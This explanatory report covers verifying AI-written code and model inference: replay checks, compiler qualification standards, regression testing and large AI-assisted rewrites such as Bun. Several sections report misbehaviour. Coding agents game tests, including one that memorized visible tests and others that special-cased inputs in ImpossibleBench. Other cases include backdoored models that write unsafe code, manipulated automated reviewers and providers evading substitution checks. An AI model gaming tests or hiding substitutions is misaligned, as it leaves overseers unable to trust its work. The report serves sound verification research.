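Token-DiFR was tested on three open models with an allowed false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Within 300 tokens, it could detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. Detecting subtler changes, such as compressing only the stored intermediate results, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A slightly altered model still picks the expected token more than 95 percent of the time, so a single short program may contain no evidence of the change.

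The method works less well when the verifier and provider use different hardware. With the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on two kinds of GPU differed so much that the standard version missed a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. A version that gives more weight to rare, large deviations worked better. One honest software implementation differed from the others about as much as a compressed configuration did, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Users therefore have to decide which differences to tolerate before setting a threshold.

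A verifier who doesn't know the seed can check how probable the provider's tokens are on average. But Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could cheat by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average looked right. Another method compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. However, valid fingerprints prove only that the model processed the text, because a provider could write any text it liked, run the real model over it and send the resulting fingerprints.

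At temperature zero, the verifier doesn't need a seed. A customer could send a few requests at that setting as a spot check, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those and a cheaper one for everything else. Every version of the check requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't run it, though its provider can use it to find bugs.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid replay, but they are still slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 500-token program would take about 15 days. Some processors can instead certify which code they ran, but most hosted model services don't offer this, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026).

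### Full and statistical reproducibility

Zhou proposes that every AI agent carry a certificate stating how reproducible it is. At the *full* level, a replay must give exactly the same output. At the *statistical* level, the share of matching characters must be at least 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. At the *none* level, a replay is inconclusive. The sender of each request signs it, so a dishonest agent can't later change the recorded input to fit its output.

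This replay is stricter than Token-DiFR in one way. The model writes a whole new answer, so an early difference can change everything after it. In 5,400 calls to nine models at temperature zero, Zhou found average match rates from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.225. Match rates averaged 0.538 for pairs of answers from the same model and 0.114 for pairs from different models.

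These numbers don't support the proposed thresholds very well. The prose threshold of 0.10 is lower than the average match between different models, so many substitutions would pass. Code has the opposite problem. Zhou describes code-writing agents as perfectly deterministic, but also reports that code outputs tend to match either above 0.95 or below 0.5, and that no single threshold gives both few false alarms and good detection. At the best overall threshold, 0.146, the rates at which same-model pairs fail and different-model pairs pass add up to about 43 percent. The paper therefore combines four measures of similarity and flags an answer that fails any of them. That should catch more substitutions, but probably also raise more false alarms.

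### False alarms and missed substitutions

Checking more answers reduces one kind of error but can increase the other. Suppose that an honest model fails 1 percent of checks because of rounding, while a substituted model fails 5 percent. If the checks are independent, the results depend on how many failures the verifier allows:

| Rule | False alarm with the honest model | Substituted model not detected |
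| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 checks, alarm at the first failure | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 checks, alarm at the first failure | 63.4% | 0.6% |
| 200 checks, alarm at the sixth failure | 1.6% | 6.2% |

With 50 checks, the honest model passes them all with probability 0.99^50, or about 60.5 percent, and the substitute with probability 0.95^50, or about 7.7 percent. Doubling the number of checks catches nearly every substitute but wrongly flags the honest model most of the time. Allowing a few failures brings both error rates below 10 percent but requires 200 replays.

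Zhou also calculates what a perfect score would prove. If a model passes n independent checks, then with confidence 1 − α it fails on at most a share

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

of similar prompts. At 99 percent confidence, 50 passes give a limit of 8.8 percent, and 500 passes give 0.9 percent. The formula doesn't say how often an honest model would manage a perfect score. It also leaves room for a model that misbehaves only on rare prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the bad behaviour, 500 random checks will miss it about 95 percent of the time.

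An agent pipeline needs a check at every step. Zhou points out that if an early agent can't be replayed, verifying a later one shows only that it handled its input faithfully, and that input may already be wrong.

### When the model itself writes unsafe code

People can train a model to write unsafe code, either all the time or only in certain situations. Zhou made secretly altered versions of three small open models and detected about 99 percent of them with only ten prompts. Subtler alterations may be harder to detect. The altered models' answers matched the originals' at a rate of just 0.057, below the average for unrelated models, whereas a more careful attacker would presumably try to leave ordinary answers unchanged. The test also needed the clean original for comparison. If the developer's only published version has the flaw, a replay will reproduce the unsafe code and the check will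 pass.

Provenance doesn't help here either, because every statement in the record can be true. The named model did receive the prompt, the named machine did build the package, and the signatures are valid. SLSA doesn't cover code quality or organizations that deliberately produce malicious software.

| Threat | What can detect it | What users have to trust or obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody replaces the finished package | Signed provenance | The build platform and its key |
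| Somebody tampers with the build | An independent rebuild; a level 3 platform makes tampering harder | The compiler, unless somebody has tested it with a second one |
| Somebody alters a downloaded model | A signature on the weights | The publisher and its key |
| A provider runs a different or compressed model | Replay against a threshold | A copy of the weights and, above temperature zero, the seed |
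| The published model writes unsafe code, by design or by mistake | Checks on the code | The reviewers, tests or proofs |

If developers store the generated code, they need to repeat the checks in the last row only when the code changes. If the model writes new code for each build, they have to repeat them for every build, even if all the signatures are valid and the model is the one they asked for.

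## Can a language model be validated or qualified as a compiler is?

If a team could trust the model itself, it wouldn't have to check every program the model writes. Most developers trust their compilers this way. That trust is based on conformance suites, random testing and mathematical proof, and each method depends on something that a language model working from an English prompt lacks.

### Conformance suites need a standard

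The classic example is Ada, a language the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s. The department wanted an Ada program to do the same thing on every computer, so it had compilers validated with an official test suite. The current version, the Ada Conformity Assessment Test Suite, contains thousands of small programs. Many run and check their own results. Others contain deliberate errors, such as assigning text to a numeric variable, and a compiler must reject these programs to pass.

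Every test in the Ada compiler test suite is based on a rule in the Ada standard. To write such a suite for English prompts, somebody would have to decide whether "sort customer records by surname" allows a program to break ties by first name, and no standard settles that. Benchmarks such as HumanEval test models on prompts, but a pass means only that the generated program satisfied the tests chosen for the benchmark.

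A compiler that passes the Ada test suite can still have bugs. But passing is better evidence of how the compiler will handle future programs than a benchmark score is for a language model, because the model may fail a test it passed on the previous run.

### Random testing needs a reference answer

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for bugs that no test author had thought of. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour, so each program has only one correct result. Each program prints a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums, so they didn't have to work out the correct one in advance. If four compilers produce programs that print the same checksum and a fifth produces one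 that prints a different checksum, at least one compiler is wrong, probably the fifth.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The testing never found a majority of the compilers agreeing on a wrong result.

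The comparison doesn't work for English prompts, because two models can disagree without either being wrong, as with the two customer programs. It could work for a model that translates C into Python, because the Python program's behavior can be checked against the C program's. But finding no errors would mean less than it does for a compiler, because even thousands of correct translations only let us estimate how often the model fails on similar programs.

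### Proof needs code that people can reason about

Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that the compiled program does only what the source allows, which is the condition from the second section. CompCert translates a program through a series of formally defined intermediate languages. For each stage, the developers proved that every step the program takes before translation corresponds to steps with the same visible effects afterwards. They combined these proofs into one for the whole chain and checked it with the proof assistant Coq.

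Yang and colleagues tested CompCert too. They found bugs, but only in what the proof didn't cover, such as the early stage that reads C code. In another case, CompCert generated an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit. They tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six processor-years and found no wrong code.

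Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a language model. The Vosti proof described earlier shows that people can reason about how a server computes a model's output, but it doesn't cover whether the output is the right program. A model's weights have no identifiable stage that translates loops or chooses registers, so a proof can't proceed stage by stage. The theorem would also be false for any model that makes even one mistake, such as treating unsigned addition in C as if it never wrapped round to zero.

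CompCert doesn't need a proof of every component, though. When it assigns values to registers, an unproved program proposes the assignment and a proved checker accepts or rejects it. A checker like this could also accept or reject a language model's output.

### When does a tool need qualification?

The evidence that safety standards require for a tool, such as a compiler, depends on what harm its mistakes could do and whether anyone would notice them. The standards don't require the tool to be correct.

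DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts them as one way to meet its rules in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from a user group of the standards' publishers, explains that a tool needs qualification if engineers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output.

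The amount of evidence depends on what the tool does and on the software's level, which runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure would have minor effects). Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarizes the three criteria for tools. Combined with the software level, they give a tool qualification level, or TQL:

| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
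| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Automates a check and could miss an error; engineers also use its result to justify skipping or reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Could miss an error, but engineers rely on it only for the check itself | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

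TQL-1, the strictest level, requires a tool to meet 76 objectives, compared with 14 at TQL-5. The Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a generator that turns diagrams into source code for level A software when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. Most tools are at TQL-5, where the evidence doesn't have to cover how the developers built the tool.

A compiler clearly falls under criterion 1, but it usually needs no qualification, because engineers verify its output by testing the compiled program. Regulators then accept the compiler only for that program. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Complier Clarifications* (2019) adds that many companies have used GCC, a free compiler, in level A projects. At level A, engineers also have to examine any machine code they can't trace directly to the source code.

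Qualification does not necessarily require a tool to produce the same output every time. DO-178B, the previous edition, limited qualification to deterministic tools, but in Order 8110.49 (2003) the FAA interpreted this loosely, counting a tool as deterministic if every possible variation of its output is correct. A compiler that picks registers at random could therefore qualify. A model that returns either of two sorting programs could meet this condition only if both were correct.

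### The automotive version

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which classifies tools by impact and error detection. *Tool impact* is TI1 if no tool malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the team can be highly confident of preventing or catching the tool's errors, TD2 if it can be moderately confident, and TD3 if its confidence is lower.

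These two ratings determine the *tool confidence level* (TCL). Despite the name, a higher level means the tool needs more evidence. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if it is rated TD2, and TCL3 if it is rated TD3. Teams can qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool using its track record, an assessment of how its developers built it, validation tests, or evidence that they followed a safety standard.

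*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether an engine's speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. If a model writes `>=` instead of `>`, the function rejects a speed of exactly 6,000. A team that always tests the limits of a range will catch this, which supports a TD1 rating for such mistakes. If the team only skims the code, TD3 is more realistic.

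Under both standards, a code-writing model gets much the same classification as a compiler:

| Question | Compiler | Model that writes source code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO-178C: could it insert an error? | Yes, criterion 1 | Yes, criterion 1 |
| Does the team verify its output? | Usually, by testing the compiled program | Only if the team checks the code against its requirements and tests the program |
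| DO-330: what if nobody verifies the output in level A software? | TQL-1 | TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262: tool impact | TI2 | TI2 |
| Error detection | TD1 with thorough tests of the compiled program, otherwise TD2 or TD3 | TD1 if reviews and tests also catch plausible code that does the wrong thing, otherwise TD2 or TD3 |
| Confidence level | TCL1 to TCL3 | TCL1 to TCL3 |
| Evidence available if it needs qualification | Test suites, bug lists, development records and years of use | Benchmark results and experience with a model that the provider may soon replace |

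The two differ most in the last row. A compiler vendor can supply requirements, a design and source code, and can test each requirement, but a model's developers can't point to the weights that implement a requirement. Qualifying a model at TQL-1 to TQL-4 would also involve the tools that built it, because the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that such tools need qualification wherever nobody verifies their output. These would presumably include the training software. A measured failure rate wouldn't be enough to qualify the model, because DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to its software levels.

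### Verifying the output instead

A team can therefore use a model without qualifying it, even for level A software, as long as the team fully verifies what the model writes.

According to Pothon's summary of DO-178C, engineers must check that source code complies with its detailed requirements and the software architecture, follows coding standards, and is testable, traceable to the requirements, accurate and consistent. Accuracy includes the longest possible running time and memory use.

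These checks can find problems that tests miss. The customer program that breaks ties by first name passed all of the developer's tests, but a reviewer who traced each part of the code to a requirement would find no requirement to compare first names. The reviewer could then ask the customer what to do about ties before Ruth Okafor gets a second letter.

A team is allowed to verify a generator's output instead of qualifying the generator, but Pothon points out that only a qualified generator might let the team skip some tests of the generated code. Skipping them is justified because the generator has already passed tests on a representative set of input files, each of which stands for a class of similar inputs. There is little reason to assume that a language model's success on one prompt carries over to similar prompts, because small changes in wording can change the whole program.

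A team can also automate some of the verification with a qualified checker. In one arrangement Pothon describes, an unqualified generator writes the code for the product, and a separately developed generator writes a reference version from the same design. A checker compares the two. Pothon's personal view, which members of the Forum disagreed about, is that the reference generator and the checker together need only TQL-5, even for level A software. The two generators mustn't share components that could cause the same error in both. If both were language models, their code would rarely match line by line, so the checker would have to determine whether two different programs do the same thing.

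### Does checking everything leave any benefit?

For safety-critical software, verification can take so much work that generating the code with a model saves little overall. But human-written code needs the same checks, so the team still saves the time it would have spent writing the first version. The net saving depends on how many faults the reviewers have to fix.

Zinovyeva and colleagues, from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, gave models the requirements and coding rules for 822 real functions and counted rule violations. The open model Qwen3-32B, without additional training, broke an average of 1.22 coding rules per C function. The checkers search for simple patterns and can raise false alarms or miss real faults. Generated C code scored better than code by AUMOVIO's engineers, but the researchers attribute this to what the checkers reward. The counts are therefore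 a poor measure of overall quality, but they suggest that reviewers would have had problems to fix.

AUMOVIO also tried the researchers' coding assistant with nine developers for two weeks. The assistant can generate code, edit it or check it against the rules. The developers reported using the checking tool most, including on code they had written themselves. That is encouraging, but a two-week trial can't show whether they would keep checking carefully after months of mostly good results. Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn in *Culture Clashes* that engineers may rely on language models too much, or reject them without good reason.

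Reviewers' time may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose a program has 12,000 lines and an engineer can carefully review 150 lines an hour, so a full review takes 80 hours. If the model is treated as an author, the team does this once and then reviews only the changes, but if the model rewrites the whole program for a weekly build, the team needs two full-time reviewers just to read the code.

The team could have another model do the review, but that model is also a tool that could miss an error, so it must be qualified to at least TQL-5 unless somebody verifies its conclusions. This is probably the easiest level for a language model to reach, because the evidence doesn't have to explain how the tool works internally. But the team would still have to define which errors the model must detect and show that it detects them, which is difficult if it may approve a program on one run and reject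 the same program on the next.

An automated reviewer may also be open to manipulation. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite experiments by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which an attacker could practise on a copy of an automated review system. The attacker got harmful changes approved in every case tested by rewording their descriptions. Zinovyeva and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to run checks themselves, instead of leaving the agent that wrote the code to decide whether to run them.

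### What happens when the model changes?

Even with compilers, a new version or a different setting can invalidate earlier tests and code coverage measurements, according to the Forum. For tools qualified under DO-178B, the FAA says teams should analyse the impact of any change to the tool or its environment.

Qualifying a hosted model under such a rule would be nearly impossible, because the team couldn't analyse changes that the provider didn't announce. Even an announced replacement can come too quickly for an aircraft project that takes years.

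A team could avoid this by downloading an open model and freezing the whole set-up, as it might with an old compiler. It would then need to requalify the model only when it chose to upgrade. But freezing the model wouldn't supply the evidence needed to qualify it initially, and the model would fall further behind newer ones each year.

If the model only writes code that the team then verifies, a model update matters much less, because the reviews and tests of the stored code remain valid. The team can use a different model for the next function without requalifying anything.

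### What regulators and industry say

The European Union's aviation safety agency applied the same rule to AI in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. An organization that relies on the output in safety-related work without such checks should, according to EASA, qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The agency added that putting a human in the loop is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

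EASA's other recent guidance is mostly about AI that operates in aviation, such as systems that assist pilots. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 it published a draft of its third concept paper on AI, open for comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to systems that may operate without a person present.

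Standards bodies are also working on how to qualify AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard due by the end of 2026.

At the same workshop, Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, argued in *AI-Based Tooling* that qualification doesn't suit AI because its results are probabilistic. Charrier also asked whether anyone can estimate how often such a tool raises false alarms or misses errors, or explain how it reaches a decision, and concluded that a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. The FAA's old interpretation suggests that varying output alone needn't rule out a tool. The larger difficulty is showing that every output the tool might produce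 is correct.

There seems to be no public example of a regulator accepting a language model as a qualified code generator. Companies and researchers are mostly trying to produce evidence about the generated code instead. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that code with little human review has no path to certification. Their system uses a model to draft Java code, then checks the code with formal methods. They describe this evidence as a step toward certification. In November 2026, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presented a similar commercial product, in which AI writes the code and the company's SPARK tools try to prove it correct.

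## What does a passing regression suite show about regenerated code?

A team that can't trust the model has to check the code, and the easiest way is usually to rerun the tests that the previous version passed. Engineers call rerunning old tests after a change *regression testing* because it is meant to find things that used to work and no longer do.

### Why a few tests are enough for a small change

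Even a suite of 10,000 tests covers only a tiny share of the inputs a program might receive. Engineers accept this because they know how little has changed since the last version. Suppose the customer program has run for two years and a programmer corrects a typo in its menu. The sorting code has not changed, so those two years of use still count as evidence that it works. The tests only have to cover what the edit could have affected.

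Many tests in an old suite also come from past faults. If a customer record without a surname once crashed the program, the developer probably fixed the crash and added a test for that case. Programmers often break the same code again, for example by removing a fix whose purpose they have forgotten.

Running every test can take hours in a large project, so teams often run only the tests that an edit could affect. They find these through *change-impact analysis*, in which a tool maps which files depend on which others and which tests use them, then follows the map from the edited file to the relevant tests. Bazel Diff does part of this job by identifying what a project has to build after a change. In *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, Nicholson (2025) describes a demonstration in which an engineer used a coding agent to rewrite Bazel Diff, aiming for 100 percent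 compatibility. The target makes sense because a selection tool that overlooks a dependency can leave a faulty change untested.

*Flaky tests*, which pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code is the same, make the results harder to interpret. They may depend on timing, the network or files that another test left behind. Even if each test in a 200-test suite fails by chance only once in 1,000 runs, about 18 percent of full runs will contain at least one false failure. Developers usually rerun a failed test on the same code, and if it passes, they suspect the test rather than the code.

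### What regeneration changes

If a model makes small edits to stored code, regression testing works much as it does for human programmers. But if the model regenerates a whole program that has been in use for two years, that use is evidence about code that no longer exists. The tests then have to support a conclusion about the entire program, although developers wrote them to supplement the evidence from use.

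Test selection stops saving time after regeneration, because every file has changed and an accurate tool would select every test. A tool with an outdated map of tests to files may do more harm by skipping tests that are needed. For example, if the map still links the surname tests to `sort.py` but the new program sorts in `report.py`, a later edit to `report.py` may not trigger those tests. The team therefore has to run the full suite and rebuild the map after each regeneration.

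Past faults also become a poorer guide to where the bugs are. The new program may never have had the bug that made the old one crash on a missing surname, and its own bugs may be in places where nobody had a reason to write a test. The old tests are still worth running, since the program must still handle a missing surname, but they no longer concentrate on the riskiest code.

Behaviour that nobody specified can change too. Engineers call this problem Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright: if a program has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it. The company that mailed its letters in two batches depended on customers with the same surname staying in file order. Nobody had specified this order, so no test checked it, but it held as long as nobody changed the sorting code. After regeneration, the first-name program can pass the whole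 suite and still send Ruth Okafor a second letter.

Adding a test with two customers named Okafor would reveal the change, but if the model regenerates the code in every build, the test may pass in one build and fail in the next. It would look flaky even though it works correctly. Running the build again tests a different program, so a pass doesn't show whether the first failure was real. To find out, the team has to keep the failed build's code and rerun the test on it.

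### Building until the tests pass

Coding agents normally run the tests, read the failures and revise the code until every test passes. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the tests then act as a reward. Many more programs pass a given set of tests than satisfy the specification, and the agent can stop at the first one that passes. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a faulty program passes by luck.

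Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can overstate quality. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the data format JSON to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked individual features. The researchers kept a second set hidden, which combined the same features without adding requirements. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests that a program passes in each set, the gap is

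Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

For a database, the visible tests might check table joins and row grouping separately, while a hidden test checks both in one query. All the models could score nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The table shows four programs from the study.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
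| Database written by an agent | 100% | 35% |
| C "compiler" that had memorized answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |
| An earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Claude's C Compiler, written by a model under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The second and third rows come from a system that generated several candidates and kept the one with the best visible score. As a result, it discarded a partly working compiler and kept one that couldn't compile anything new. Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together, as in the database.

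The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size predicted the gap only roughly. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models would probably do better than those in the study, which included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

The researchers call the gap "reward hacking", but an imperfect program written without cheating would probably also do worse on the hidden tests, because they combine features, which is harder. Some hidden test sets are also small. The database had only 11 hidden tests, so each counted for about nine percentage points. For a team deciding whether to ship, though, it hardly matters whether the agent cheated or failed to connect the features.

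When agents could also see tests of feature combinations, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

Claude's C Compiler had a different weakness, in that it accepted some invalid programs. It passed a standard collection of more than 900 C programs that its developers had used, but those programs were all valid, so they didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. It compiled a program that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters, and another that defined the same variable twice. Most of its roughly 50 failures on the hidden tests came from accepting invalid programs. A suite that also included programs a compiler must reject, as the Ada test suite described in the previous section does, could have exposed the problem.

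Old suites can also contain tests that are wrong. Suppose the company decides to sort customers with the same surname by first name, but nobody removes an old test that expects file order. A correct program will fail that test, and the agent should report the conflict instead of making the test pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the specification, then told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A model could therefore pass only by disobeying one of these instructions. With one expected answer changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve repairing real projects, but only 2.9 percent of those based on LiveCodeBench, which are short contest problems.

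These rates depended heavily on the set-up. In a version with two directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the repair tasks, but only 9 percent when it could stop and ask for a human. That option reduced the rate much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but some still wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

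Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. The precautions take little effort, however. A team can prevent the agent from changing the tests, confirm that every test ran, and let the agent stop when a test contradicts the specification.

### Large rewrites that passed their tests

The best argument for relying on an existing suite comes from large rewrites. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several from the past few months, at companies including Shopify, X and Discord. One of the best documented is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser.

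In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), Bun's creator, describes moving it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines without comments. One engineer, supervising about 64 copies of Claude at peak, produced a Rust version that passed every test in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.)

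Bun's test suite was unusually well suited to checking regenerated code. The tests were in TypeScript, so the same ones could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests and that he confirmed by hand that they were running.

The tests found many problems. When automated testing began, 972 of the roughly 4,200 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Old tests can also reject an improvement. One test for the configuration format TOML expected an error when a file nested 25,000 tables inside each other. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

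The agents relied on code review as well as tests. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code and looked for reasons it might be wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors but released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

By the time Sumner published his account in July, about eight weeks after merging the new code, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, or roughly one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Bun's Zig code had a necessary operation inside an assertion (a check that a condition holds), and the operation always ran. The Rust code used a kind of assertion that is removed from release builds, the versions users receive, so the operation was removed too. Updating a web page during development then failed in some cases,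 but only in release builds, so a test on a debug build couldn't have caught the bug.

Another fault came from a temporary number that the model had left in the code, which reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed, but a test project would have to be enormous to reach it. A third fault appeared when Bun read text in a two-byte encoding with an odd number of bytes. The old version ignored the last byte, while the new one crashed.

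These cases fit the weakness in the reasoning about past faults, because years of bugs in the Zig code had given nobody a reason to test for differences between Zig and Rust.

After the merge, the team added *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to provoke failures. By July, fuzzing had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. The team also completed 11 rounds of security review. Some of the problems these methods found may have existed before the rewrite.

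Sumner says that Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version in June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it switched. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, so the rewrite may well have made Bun more reliable overall despite the 19 regressions.

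GitHub worked more slowly when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub, the engineer who led the work, reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that it produced 800,000 lines of production code. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the move took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes), with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. That is an average of about 6,250 lines of finished code per request. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all of the new code.

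Moving in steps preserves part of the usual reasoning about small changes. When a test fails, the developers have a few thousand lines to search, and the parts they replaced earlier have already had some use. Smaller changes are also more realistic for people to review, although 6,250 lines would still take more than 40 hours at the 150 lines an hour used in the previous section. Sumner rejected moving in steps for Bun because it needs temporary code to connect the two languages.

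Both projects had existing code to work from, which a build from a prompt lacks. In Bun's case, the model translated the old code file by file, and reviewers could compare the two versions. The old code settled thousands of questions that no specification covered. A model that regenerates the customer program from "sort customer records by surname" has no old code to show how it should order several customers named Okafor.

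### Comparing the old program with the new one

If the old program still exists, the team can use it as the test oracle. In *differential testing*, the team runs both versions on the same inputs and looks for different outputs, much as Csmith compared C compilers. Recorded traffic is a good source of inputs because it contains the odd cases that real users produce. If the company saved last year's customer files, it could run both programs on all of them. Any file with two people called Okafor might reveal that the rule for ties had changed, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

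The replay must not send letters or charge anybody's card again. Outputs can also differ harmlessly, for instance because they include the time. The team can find differences that occur without any change in the code by running the old program twice on the same input, and then ignore them.

*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that automates much of this. The add-on compares the old and new programs on identical inputs, allows declared tolerances for calculations that involve rounding, and generates extra edge cases. Its best verdict is "PROVEN", which is misleading because agreement on some inputs doesn't prove that the programs always agree. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* similarly includes equivalence testing in a tool for translating C into Rust.

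A difference in behavior between the old and new programs doesn't show which one is right. All 128 bugs fixed in Bun could appear as differences. A fault that the model copied from the old code would not appear, and the Rust version of Bun did inherit at least one counting error from the Zig version. Recorded traffic also can't reveal a problem triggered only by an input nobody has sent yet.

### Testing rules instead of examples

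A *property-based test* checks a rule, such as one of the sorting conditions from the first section (same records, surnames in order), on many generated inputs. Unlike a comparison with the old version, it also works for a new program. But both sorting programs meet those conditions, so the team would need a third rule that customers with the same surname stay in file order.

The choice of inputs also matters. Suppose each generated file has five customers. If the generator picks surnames at random from a list of ten, about 70 percent of files will contain at least one tie, compared with only about 0.1 percent if the list has 10,000. A few hundred tests would almost certainly expose the first-name program with the short list, but could easily miss it with the long one.

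Properties survive regeneration better than many ordinary tests because they describe the program's results instead of its internal functions. But someone has to notice that file order matters before writing a property for it, and they may notice this through a comparison on real files.

### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* measures whether a suite would notice a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on them. If a test fails, the suite has caught that mutant. The mutation score is

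caught mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one whose change makes no difference to the program's behaviour.

For the file-order program, one mutant might reverse the order, another might drop the last customer, and a third might break ties by first name. The developer's original tests would catch the first two but miss the third because they contain no ties, for a score of two out of three. The surviving mutant shows that the suite needs a test with a tie.

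Mutation scores are more informative than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The developer's tests could run every line of the file-order program and still miss the third mutant. Sion and April cite research finding that catching mutants correlates with catching real faults, while coverage is only weakly related to fault detection once the number of tests is taken into account.

After regeneration, the team has to recalculate the mutation score with mutants of the new program, because a suite that caught every mutant of the old one may never run a branch that the model has just added. The tool Turner describes also inserts faults to see whether the tests catch them.

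### Keeping some tests from the agent

SpecBench's hidden tests were useful because the agents couldn't adjust their programs to pass them. A team can create its own hidden tests by writing some from the specification and storing them where the coding agent can't access them. Hiding all the tests made agents less successful in ImpossibleBench, so it makes sense to let the agent see some.

Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small online services written by agents. The original programs were correct, but the agents' tests missed some of the faults. Another copy of the model, working from the specification without seeing the first copy's conversation, wrote tests that caught more. So an agent can write a correct program but leave it with tests that miss faults introduced later. The second copy's tests occasionally expected wrong answers, so someone has to check whether a failure comes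 from the program or the test. Whether a different model would write better tests is a separate question.

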